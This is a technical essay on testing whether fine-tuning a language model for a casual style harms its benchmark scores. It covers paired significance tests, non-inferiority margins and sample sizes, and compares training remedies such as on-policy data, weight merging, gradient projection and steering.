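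A control for DPO needs pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers have no consistent difference in style. One can swap the chosen and rejected labels in a random half of the style pairs, so that the model trains on the same text but neither style is preferred on average. This control is imperfect because contradictory labels keep the margins small, so the gradient from each pair barely shrinks during training. Another option is to sample two answers in the original style from the starting model and have a judge pick the better one. That adds a preference for quality, which could itself raise benchmark scores.

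If the style-trained model and the control lose the same amount of benchmark performance, rewriting the pairs in a different tone is unlikely to help. Changing the prompts, the source of the answers or the amount of training is more likely to help. The developer should still decide whether to release the model by comparing it with the original, since users experience the whole loss whatever its cause.

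A null test, which compares the original model with itself so that the true difference is zero, is also useful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes one. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice at temperature zero with the same command, and 1.3% of its results still changed between right and wrong. With different software or hardware, up to 2.8% changed, because tiny rounding errors can lead to a different token. On one benchmark, a different type of GPU raised the score by 0.53 points. If the null test finds a significant loss, the problem is probably in the test set-up.

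### Prompts and decoding settings

The original and newly trained models should receive identical prompts, including the same chat template, which consists of the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply and any default instructions. Training software may save a different template or system prompt with the new model, and the benchmark would then measure the combined effect of that change and the training.

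In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) checked for such differences by computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every full prompt, and analyzed only questions whose hashes matched. Some public leaderboard results failed a more basic check because the original and compressed models had answered different sets of questions.

Both models should also use the same decoding settings, which control how they generate text. A length limit that never affected the original could cut off a chattier model before it gives its final answer. The temperature should be the one users will get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test and can even make the average score less precise.

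A better way to reduce noise is to generate several answers to each question and average their scores. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, and four reduce it by half. Additional answers cannot reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

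### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A test can't show that training damaged a capability if the original model already scores no better than guessing. A score near zero can also point to a fault in the scoring, as it probably did for the Qwen model on the mathematics test Çalık and Akkus used. Kübler and colleagues left the same test out of their analysis of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because a parsing problem had brought even the original model's score close to zero.

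A model that has lost some ability may still score near 100% on a benchmark if the questions are easy enough. A developer who sees 98% before and after training should add harder questions of the same kind.

Kübler and colleagues suggest a way to find uninformative questions, which a model always gets right or always gets wrong. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3, and 5,604 questions met this definition. Leaving them out nearly halved the test while keeping 86–89% of the changes that two kinds of compression caused. Leaving such questions out is riskier for style training, because a new habit such as ending every reply with an emoji can make the model fail tasks that the original model never failed.

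### Two ways to score multiple choice

A multiple-choice test can be scored from the model's token probabilities or from its written answer. In the first method, the model's choice is usually taken to be the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply. In the second, a program looks for the letter in the model's written reply.

The results can differ widely for models trained to chat. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives these MMLU scores, in percent:

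| Model | First token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 53.2 | 53.6 |

*My Answer is C* (2024) likewise found that first-token scores misrepresented what instruct models wrote and depended more on the format of the prompt.

Style training can widen the gap between a model's first-token score and its written answers. A model that has learned to open with "Ooh, good one!" no longer gives its answer in the first token. First-token scoring still ranks the letters A to D at that position, even when all four are very improbable. The score could therefore fall even if the model still writes the right answer, or stay level even if its written answers get worse. The written answer should be the main result because it is closer to what a user sees. The first-token score is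 a useful second check on whether the model still ranks the correct option highest.

### Answers that the scoring program misses

When a benchmark uses written answers, a program has to extract the result from the text, so the score also depends on the extraction rule. Singh tested an unmodified Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when the same answers were scored with a different rule.

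The failure rate varies greatly between models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the extraction program failed on 47.4% of MMLU-Pro answers from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, but on only 1.3% of those from Gemma 3 27B. A change of style can also change the failure rate for a single model. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested models with compressed language, and some appeared to become more accurate when they wrote shorter answers, partly because the program could read those answers more easily. For one Gemma model, the share of readable answers to science and mathematics questions rose from 49% to 88%. The study therefore does not report accuracy gains where the program could read fewer than 95% of the original answers.

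A chatty style could lower a benchmark score by making answers harder to extract, even if they are as accurate as before. Most tests count an unreadable answer as wrong, so the score is the extraction rate multiplied by the accuracy of the readable answers. If that accuracy is 80% both before and after training, but the extraction rate falls from 98% to 90%, the score drops from 78.4% to 72.0%.

The developer should report the extraction rate for each model and have a person read a sample of the failures without knowing which model wrote them. The developer should also score every answer with both a strict rule and a lenient one. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tracks how the gap between strict and lenient scores changes across versions of commercial models. If only the strict score falls, the model probably still reaches the right results but presents them differently. That is still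 a loss when another program has to read the output.

### Comparing the models question by question

Suppose the original model passes 420 of IFEval's 541 prompts and the style-trained model passes 390, a loss of 5.5 points. This is smaller than the nine-point IFEval losses in two of the human-like runs. The results might line up as follows:

| | Trained model passes | Trained model fails |
|---|---|---|
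| **Original passes** | 360 | 60 |
| **Original fails** | 30 | 91 |

The 451 prompts on which the models agree give no evidence about which is better. All of that evidence comes from the 90 flips, the prompts that one model passes and the other fails. If training had made no difference on average, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split. With $b$ flips from pass to fail and $c$ from fail to pass,

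$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{60 - 30}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 3.2$$

Here $z$ is the loss divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a value above about 2 significant. A split at least this unfavourable would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tests.

An unpaired test treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of prompts. With pass rates of 77.6% and 72.1%, it gives

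$$z = \frac{0.0555}{\sqrt{(0.776 \times 0.224 + 0.721 \times 0.279)/541}} \approx 2.1$$

The unpaired test overestimates the noise because it treats the two models' results as independent, even though the same prompts tend to be easy or hard for both. Either test would detect this loss. But if only 50 prompts had gone from pass to fail, the paired $z$ would have been 2.2 and the unpaired $z$ 1.4, so only the paired test would have shown a significant loss.

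Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's test that uses exact binomial probabilities and checks only for losses. In one of their comparisons, it detected a 0.3-point loss on about 20,000 questions.

### What the flips add to the score

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (*Accuracy is Not All You Need*, 2024) proposed reporting flips because compressed models often match the original's accuracy while getting different questions right. Singh later examined 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models from public records. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in half of those, at least 7.2% of the questions had flipped.

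More flips do not necessarily mean a worse model. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B with almost the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first scored the same as the original, while the second scored 0.8 points lower. A developer should therefore report the flips and the net change separately.

The same net change can also affect users in different ways. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) points out that a 2-point gain could be a slight improvement everywhere, a large improvement on a few questions, or a mixture of gains and losses. A 2-point loss is just as ambiguous, and a concentrated loss matters more if it falls on a task the product depends on.

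Finding which questions were affected requires sampling several answers to each, because a single change between right and wrong may be chance. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* counts a question as reliably worse only if its pass rate falls by an amount that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It classes other questions as reliably improved, practically equivalent or inconclusive.

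### Questions that belong together

These tests assume that the questions are independent, which is often untrue. DROP, for example, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. In Miller's analysis of 9,622 DROP questions about 588 passages, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

The problem also affects multilingual tests. MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and grouping the translations nearly doubled the standard error. Paraphrases of the same question are not independent either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40–60% too small. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library designed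 for such paired and grouped results.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a test has 200 questions, and after training the model's answers go from right to wrong on 12 of them and from wrong to right on 8. The net loss is 2 points and $z$ is only 0.9, so the difference is not significant. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 6.4. The test is too small to distinguish a slight improvement from a serious loss, so it does not show that the model's ability is intact. If a developer treated a non-significant difference as proof of preservation, using fewer questions would make that result easier to get.

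A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first sets a margin, $m$, the largest loss that would be acceptable. The trained model passes only if the data rule out a loss of that size or more:

$$L + 1.645 \cdot \mathrm{SE} < m$$

$L$ is the observed loss, SE is its paired standard error, and 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% level. With this rule, a model whose true loss equals the margin would pass only about 5% of the time. In the 200-question example, the left side is about 5.7 points, which would satisfy a margin of 6 points but not one of 5.

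The margin, or the largest acceptable loss, depends on what the model is for. It might be 1 point on GSM8K and 3 on trivia for a mathematics tutor, and the reverse for a companion chatbot. Singh reviewed 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None included a margin set in advance, and none came with question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

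### How many questions it takes

If the true loss is zero and a share $p$ of the questions flip, the number of questions needed is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, p}{m^2}$$

The value 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a model that has lost nothing. For a margin of 1 point and a flip rate of 10%, $n$ is about 6,200. The table gives $n$ for other margins and flip rates.

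| Share of questions that flip | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,092 | 773 | 344 |
| 10% | 6,183 | 1,546 | 687 |
| 20% | 12,366 | 3,092 | 1,374 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. A small true loss also increases the number substantially. If the model has lost half a point, ruling out a 1-point loss takes about 24,700 questions at a 10% flip rate, because the test must distinguish a loss of 0.5 points from a loss of 1 point.

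Singh uses the same formula to plan equivalence tests, which must rule out a gain as well as a loss. These tests have a power of about 60%, rather than the stated 80%. Reaching 80% would take about 8,600 questions in the 1-point example.

The number of questions needed depends more on the flip rate than on the difficulty of the test. Among the compressed models, the typical flip rate was 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, so a 2-point margin required about 2,160 questions on MMLU but only about 750 on GPQA, even though GPQA is harder. These rates may not apply to style training, but a developer can estimate the right rate from a pilot run with a few hundred questions.

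IFEval has 541 prompts, which is too few for a strict check. A 2-point margin needs about 800 prompts if about 5% of them flip, as is typical of compressed models on this test. In the worked example, nearly 17% flipped, which would require about 2,600 prompts. At that rate, the narrowest margin IFEval can support with 80% power is about 4.4 points. The developer can accept a wider margin, sample several answers per prompt or write more prompts with instructions that a program can check.

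### Results from many benchmarks

Testing more abilities also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests for a loss at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests would use a 0.25% level.

Kübler and colleagues combine benchmarks in three ways. The first pools all the flips, which works best when a small loss affects many tests. The second uses the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and simulates how strong that evidence would be by chance. The third, Fisher's method, combines the benchmarks' p-values and is a compromise between the other two. They flag a model if any of the three methods detects a loss at the chosen significance level, so at a level of 5% the false-alarm rate is at most 15%.

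If a model must pass every non-inferiority test, the developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because wrongly concluding that everything was preserved requires at least one test to miss an unacceptable loss. But a model that has lost nothing will often fail at least one test. With ten independent tests at 80% power, it passes all ten only about 11% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes a little more than twice as many questions in each test. It is more practical to set margins for the three or four abilities that matter most and treat poor results on the other tests as warnings to investigate.

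### Variation between training runs

All these tests compare two particular models. A different random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of LoRA's matrices, would have produced a slightly different trained model. If the developer plans to release one model, testing that model is enough. Showing that a training method preserves performance requires several training runs with different seeds.

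Suppose three training runs lose 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 points on a benchmark. The average loss is 1.5 points, but with so few runs the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 3.7. Testing the same three models on more questions would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from differences between runs.

Singh found a similar instability when comparing two methods of compressing models. Each method used a small sample of text to adjust the compressed model, and Singh repeated the comparison with five random samples. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. The experiment involved no style training, but it shows that a comparison based on a single run can easily rank the methods incorrectly.

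If a developer trains 20 versions and keeps the one with the best score, that score is also inflated, as it is when developers privately test model variants on Arena and keep the best. The developer should choose the version using one set of questions and run the final non-inferiority test on another.

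## Which training choices protect benchmark scores, and what do they cost in style?

The best-supported ways to protect benchmark scores are to train on answers close to the model's own, to stop training early, and to scale down the weight changes afterwards. Stopping early and scaling down both lose some of the new style. A system prompt leaves the weights untouched and can produce as strong a style as training, but a user can more easily get the model to drop it. Most of the comparisons come from safety, mathematics or instruction-following training, so they are useful for choosing which methods to try in style training, but not for predicting how many benchmark points each will save.

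### The frontier and the choice of checkpoint

Each training run produces a gain in style and a loss of capability, so a developer can plot it as a point on a graph. The frontier is the set of runs for which no other run has both a larger style gain and a smaller capability loss. Comparing methods by their frontiers is fairer than comparing single runs, since a method may lose little capability only because it barely changed the model.

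Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, drew such frontiers for mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data, kept those within two points of the frontier, and fitted a curve to them. For style training, checkpoints saved during a few runs can provide the points for such a curve with less compute.

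The slope of the frontier shows how much benchmark accuracy a model loses as its style improves. Between the most accurate checkpoint and the one with the highest win rate in Najafi and Fyshe's DPO runs, the 360-million-parameter model gained 9.1 points of win rate for each point of benchmark accuracy it lost, the 1-billion-parameter model gained 1.2, and the 8-billion-parameter model gained only 0.3.

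The developer fixes a limit on benchmark losses, then picks the checkpoint with the highest style score among those that pass the non-inferiority test. In an invented example, the standard error of the IFEval loss is 1 point and the limit is 3 points.

| Updates | Style win rate | IFEval loss | Upper limit of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 70% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 74% | 3.0 | 4.6 |
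| 80 | 73% | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 76% | 6.5 | 8.1 |

The checkpoint at 40 updates is the right choice. The one at 60 has an observed benchmark loss of exactly 3 points, but the true loss could easily be larger. The one at 80 is worse than the one at 60 on both style and benchmark score. The second 20 updates lowered the benchmark score by 0.7 points and raised the win rate by 8 points, while the third 20 lowered the benchmark score by 1.8 points and raised the win rate by only 4.

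### Five ways of running DPO on the same data

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies using 10,000 safety training examples. The table shows the paper's DPO runs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Safety is the score on StrongReject, which tests resistance to harmful requests, and all changes are in points relative to the original model. Merging averages the trained weights with the original ones, and gradient projection removes part of each training step.

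| Method | Safety | IFEval | MMLU | Safety gained per IFEval point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | +41.1 | −26.1 | −4.9 | 1.6 |
| LoRA | +30.8 | −8.3 | −1.4 | 3.7 |
| Merging | +16.6 | −3.9 | −0.7 | 4.2 |
| Mixed-in general data | +0.7 | −2.8 | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gradient projection | +29.3 | −3.5 | +0.5 | 8.3 |

The last column favors methods that stop early, since the first safety gains tend to come with the smallest benchmark losses. Comparing LoRA with gradient projection is fairer because their safety gains are almost the same. Projection lost less than half as much on IFEval as LoRA did. On Qwen 2.5 7B, all five methods lost between 0.9 and 2.8 points on IFEval. The gap between the smallest and largest losses is about ten prompts, too few to rank the methods.

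Sun and colleagues summarize their results by averaging the percentage changes in ten test scores. The individual scores are more informative. The average is misleading because a rise from 1.9% to 3.05% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, counts as a gain of about 61%.

### Limits on drift

β and the reference model limit drift in DPO by reducing the push on a pair once the model has learned it. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, isolated this effect on mathematics. Qwen3 8B wrote solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the wrong ones with as few edits as possible, which gave about 4,000 pairs. The researchers then trained the model with SFT on the corrected solutions, with DPO on the pairs, and with a third loss that uses only the corrected solutions but includes the reference model:

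$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,\rho(y_w))\big]$$

Here $\rho(y_w)$ is the chosen answer's log-ratio, as in the DPO loss. The model's IFEval score fell steadily during training with SFT and rose slightly with DPO. With the third loss, the score was about as stable as with DPO, even though that loss uses no rejected answers.

The gradients explain the difference. SFT gives every answer a weight of 1, however well the model has learned it. In the third loss, the weight shrinks as the log-ratio to the reference model grows, much like DPO's pair weight. The effect is similar to early stopping applied to each answer separately. With β = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 when the log-ratio reaches 20 and to 0.007 when it reaches 50.

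Maiya and colleagues added a likelihood term for the chosen answers. An ordinary likelihood term can counteract likelihood displacement, but it keeps raising the answers' probability at full strength. A term that includes the reference model would also raise their probability, but its effect would then fade. Lin and Han found that training only on corrected solutions also made the wrong ones more probable, because the two shared most of their text. Their final method combines the reference-model term with a matching one that makes the wrong solution less probable. It raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy by an average of 6.2% across mathematics and other tasks.

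*Thomson* (2026), which describes continual training of large models, also adds a supervised term to DPO on tasks where the model needs help with instruction following or output format. Its developers had dropped a separate SFT stage because SFT quickly damaged general ability.

LoRA is a less dependable way to limit drift. In the safety experiments by Sun and colleagues, Llama's IFEval score fell less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning under DPO, but it fell more under SFT, to 51.2 with LoRA and 57.1 with full fine-tuning. When DPO followed SFT, Llama scored 16.8 with LoRA and 43.3 with full fine-tuning, while Qwen scored 29.4 with LoRA and 51.9 with full fine-tuning. A low rank doesn't limit the size of an update, so the developer still needs to measure the drift.

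### KL divergence as a warning sign

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting without a test of every old ability. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This measure uses answers sampled from the original model and calculates how much less probable training has made them, whereas the RLHF penalty uses answers sampled from the model being trained. For a style run, the developer would sample a few hundred answers to style prompts from the original model once, then calculate the change in their probability at every checkpoint.

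In the first test of the idea, a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, which could make it forget how to classify pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker relation between KL divergence and loss on other tasks, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. Pooling tasks probably accounts for part of the difference, because KL divergence depends on the kind of prompt and the length of the answers. Reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, produced a KL divergence of 70.6 in Llama 3.2 1B with no loss on other tasks. SFT on instruction following produced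 a lower divergence in the same model, 61.1, but a loss of 26.2 points. A developer can therefore use KL divergence to compare checkpoints on one fixed set of prompts, but cannot assume that a value that was safe for one task is safe for another. Even on a single task, a higher KL divergence did not always mean a larger loss.

Dividing KL divergence by answer length makes the values more comparable. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave five models of up to 32 billion parameters safety training and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, varying the learning rate and the number of passes, with and without LoRA. Helpfulness fell as KL divergence grew and nearly collapsed for all the models at about 0.3 per token, a level to stay well below. The switch to "Sure thing" in the earlier example adds 0.37 at one position, or less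 than 0.004 per token in a 100-token answer, so a style run that approaches 0.3 is probably changing much more than greetings.

### On-policy data

On-policy training tends to keep KL divergence small because it can only reweight answers that the model already gives. Chen and colleagues trained instruct models on one task at a time and measured the average drop on the others, including mathematics and safety. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the training answers for SFT, while in reinforcement learning the model learned from its own answers, with a reward of 1 for each correct one. Each cell shows the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the others, in points.

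| Trained task | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, RL | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT improved instruction following more than reinforcement learning did, but it did far more damage to the model's other abilities, including ordinary conversation. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 23.5% after SFT on instruction following and to zero after SFT on Countdown, while reinforcement learning left it between 41% and 43%. The zero suggests that the model answered every prompt as if it were a number puzzle, so some of that loss may reflect a change in how it responds by default rather than a lost ability to converse.

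Removing the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning had little effect on forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that omits the usual reward normalization also forgot little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the on-policy answers limited the forgetting. This is compatible with Lin and Han's result, because a reference model adds little when a model keeps learning from its own current answers. When the training answers are fixed in advance, the reference model limits drift in a way that SFT does not.

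The algorithm may matter less than the answers it leads the model to give. In the digit experiment, each image had several correct labels, since any even digit was right for an even number. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions and used those for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Similarly, a prompt has many equally casual answers, so a developer can choose the one the model is already most likely to produce.

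Sampling answers once from the original model may not be enough to prevent forgetting. When Chen and colleagues trained models by SFT on correct answers the models had produced before training, forgetting remained severe. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data eliminated most or all forgetting in Qwen models, and accuracy on the trained task matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT. Generating answers once per pass also takes much less compute than generating them at every step.

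To make on-policy style pairs, the model being trained writes both the casual and the plain answer. If there is a second round, the latest checkpoint writes new pairs. This limits the style, since the model can't learn a voice from its own answers if it can't produce that voice when prompted. A larger model can write better examples, but training on them causes less forgetting when the two models are similar. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers from Qwen3 32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B than in Qwen3 14B. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reports that DPO may fail to learn from chosen answers to which the model assigns very low probability, and proposes a short SFT stage first to make them more likely. That stage could bring back the forgetting that DPO avoids.

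### Why DPO and SimPO seem to disagree

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained models on fixed pairs of science answers with SimPO, which has no reference model. This caused about as much forgetting as SFT. On-policy reinforcement learning caused little forgetting whether or not it used wrong answers, so they concluded that learning from bad examples doesn't protect against forgetting. Thede and colleagues, by contrast, found that DPO caused far smaller losses than instruction tuning, and they credit the reference model.

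The reference model could explain both results. Suppose the original model gives a rejected answer a log-probability 200 higher than the chosen answer's, which can easily happen with long answers from another model. The version of SimPO in the experiment trains on the pair at almost full strength until the model reverses that ranking, a change of about 200. DPO with β = 0.1 measures change from the starting point, so the pair's weight falls to 0.05 after a change of only 30.

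The experiments differ in two other ways. The rejected answers for SimPO came from an outside model, so both answers in each pair were off-policy. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods at equal performance on the new task, while Thede and colleagues compared them at equal amounts of data. In the equal-data comparison, DPO may have reduced benchmark scores less partly because the model learned less of the new task.

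Lin and Han's same-data experiment suggests that a reference model helps protect benchmark scores, although the preference pairs were also close to the model's own writing, which could also explain the result. In Saeidi and colleagues' experiment, DPO, which uses a reference model, and SimPO, which doesn't, both lowered a Llama model's GSM8K score by about 14 points. A reference model therefore seems to help, but not enough to prevent losses when the preference pairs are unsuitable.

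### Mixing in general data

Mixing general or instruction-following examples into style training helps the model keep its old abilities. OpenAI's use of pretraining text in training InstructGPT is the classic example. But general data can also teach the model to keep its old style.

In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, adding 10,000 general preference pairs to the 10,000 safety examples removed almost all of the safety gain under DPO. In general pairs, the preferred answer usually does what the user asked, which conflicts with learning to refuse. Under SFT, the mixture kept 36% of Llama's safety gain and raised its IFEval score by only 1.5 points over plain SFT. *Thomson* reports that general ability declined under SFT even when a broad training mixture included general data.

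Formal answers marked as chosen would undermine a casual style in the same way. It would be better to write the extra pairs for tasks at risk and let the style vary only where the task allows it. For a prompt that asks for exactly 50 words, the chosen answer could be casual and 50 words long, and the rejected one casual and too long. For a prompt that asks for a bare number, the chosen answer would be just the number. The IFEval score of Nie and colleagues' social chatbot rose while annotators were correcting replies that broke instructions, which offers some support for this approach.

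### Averaging the weights before and after training

Merging moves the finished model part of the way back towards the original:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_{\mathrm{original}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\mathrm{trained}} - \theta_{\mathrm{original}})$$

Averaging the original and trained weights, with weight λ on the trained ones, gives the original model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. With LoRA, this only requires multiplying the added update by λ. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that averaging works when both sets of weights lie in the same basin, a region where the loss stays low along the line between them. Separately trained networks may need their neurons reordered first. A lightly fine-tuned model usually stays in the same basin because it starts from the original weights.

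Small values of λ are attractive if the benchmark score changes smoothly with λ and peaks at the original model. Near that peak, the benchmark loss grows with the square of λ, while the style gain grows roughly in proportion to λ. At half strength, the model would have half the style gain and a quarter of the benchmark loss. The merged models of Sun and colleagues loosely follow this pattern. The table compares each merged model with its fully trained counterpart, except for DPO on Qwen, where the IFEval loss was too small for fractions of it to be meaningful.

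| Model and training | Safety gain kept | IFEval loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 51% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 40% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT then DPO | 62% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 48% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT then DPO | 56% | 31% |

In all five cases, merging gave back a larger share of the lost performance than of the safety gain.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) has the fullest curves for merging pretrained models with their instruct versions. Instruction training had made the models badly overconfident. On GPQA, the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.1% with a calibration error of 0.320. At λ = 0.7, the merged model scored 33.0%, higher than either of the models it combined, with a calibration error of 0.065. On BBH, λ = 0.9 kept the instruct model's accuracy and reduced the calibration error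 from 0.198 to 0.074. For Gemma 12B and 27B, the best merge scored more than 4 points above the instruct model on MMLU-Pro.

Hu and colleagues suggest a default merging weight of 0.5, which suits knowledge tests better than style training. As their models moved towards the pretrained model, instruction following weakened and toxicity increased. In a style run, the original model is already an instruct model, so merging with it should restore instruction following, but would not fix any overconfidence it already had.

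### Projecting the updates

Gradient projection acts during training. Sun and colleagues estimate which directions in the space of weights affect general abilities, and remove those directions from each safety update. Every few steps, they compute the gradient of the loss on small sets of general examples and turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, the columns of a matrix $U$. If $g$ is the gradient of the safety loss, the update uses

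$$\tilde g = g - U U^{\top} g$$

If $g$ is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The step still lowers the safety loss but, for a very small step, doesn't change the loss on the general examples.

Projection protects only what its examples represent. On Qwen, examples of helpful answers alone left the SimpleQA score at 1.9%, while examples about truthfulness raised it to 3.2%. A developer training style would instead choose examples of instruction following and mathematics. About 100 to 200 examples per direction were enough. SFT with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT and 4 hours 5 minutes for SFT with mixed-in data.

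The results are promising, but the explanation is incomplete. Projection raised Qwen's safety score after DPO from 63.6 to 72.6, although removing part of the safety gradient should, if anything, slow the learning of safety. The IFEval score also varied between 61.2 and 64.3 with the number of examples, showing no clear trend, and that range is wider than many of the differences between methods. Since all the main experiments used safety training, I would consider projection for a style run only if simpler remedies have failed.

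### Leaving the weights alone

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts, activation steering and training as ways to give a model an emotional tone or a personality. The table shows results for emotion on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge. Fluency and coherence are scored out of 5.

| Method | Replies with the target emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
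|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| System prompt | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| System prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Steering at two middle layers | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Human raters ranked the methods in much the same order. The comparison probably understates what good style pairs can do, because the training methods used different datasets and the DPO data were collections of emotional text rather than matched answers to the same prompt. The comparison also measures expression in single replies, whereas Maiya and colleagues tested persistence and found that trained personas did better than prompts.

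A system prompt can change a model's behaviour even though it can't damage the weights. Models trained to be joyful were less likely to correct false information in a question and easier to talk into harmful answers. Prompting a model to be joyful also made it easier to talk into harmful answers. The developer needs to run the same accuracy tests on a prompted model as on a trained one.

Steering allows finer control of intensity. Xu and colleagues describe steering and LoRA as versions of the same operation, in which a multiplier $m$ sets the strength of a change:

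$$h' = (W_0 + m\,BA)\,h + b \quad\text{(LoRA)}, \qquad h' = W_0 h + b + m\,v \quad\text{(steering)}$$

Here $h$ is a layer's input, $b$ is its fixed bias term and $v$ is the steering vector. Setting $m = 0$ turns a LoRA adapter off and restores the original model exactly, so an application could use the adapter for conversation and turn it off for code or for output that another program reads. Benchmark losses would then occur only where the adapter is on. However, the voice would change abruptly, and the application would need a reliable way to classify requests.

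### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning $z$ and then a final answer $y$, and users usually want a change of style only in $y$. The log-probability of the whole output splits accordingly:

$$\log \pi(z, y \mid x) = \log \pi(z \mid x) + \log \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

A developer can generate a chain of reasoning once with the original model, then have the model write a plain and a casual answer from it. If the chosen and rejected answers follow the same reasoning, the term for that reasoning cancels from the DPO margin, as it would for any shared opening, so the pair contains no direct signal about how to reason.

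The reasoning could still change, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the final answer. A switchable adapter avoids this by staying off until the model begins its final answer. That answer may still misstate a correct result from the reasoning, so it needs its own test.

This design follows from the mathematics of DPO. Çalık and Akkus, Li and colleagues, and Maiya and colleagues all used models that answer directly, so their results can't show how well it works. Ordinary training on chat answers looks risky for reasoning models, since Shi and colleagues' DeepSeek-R1 model lost 27 points on GSM8K even without a change of tone.

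### A recipe for one style run

Suppose a developer wants an 8-billion-parameter instruct model to talk more casually without losing more than 3 points on IFEval or 2 on GSM8K.

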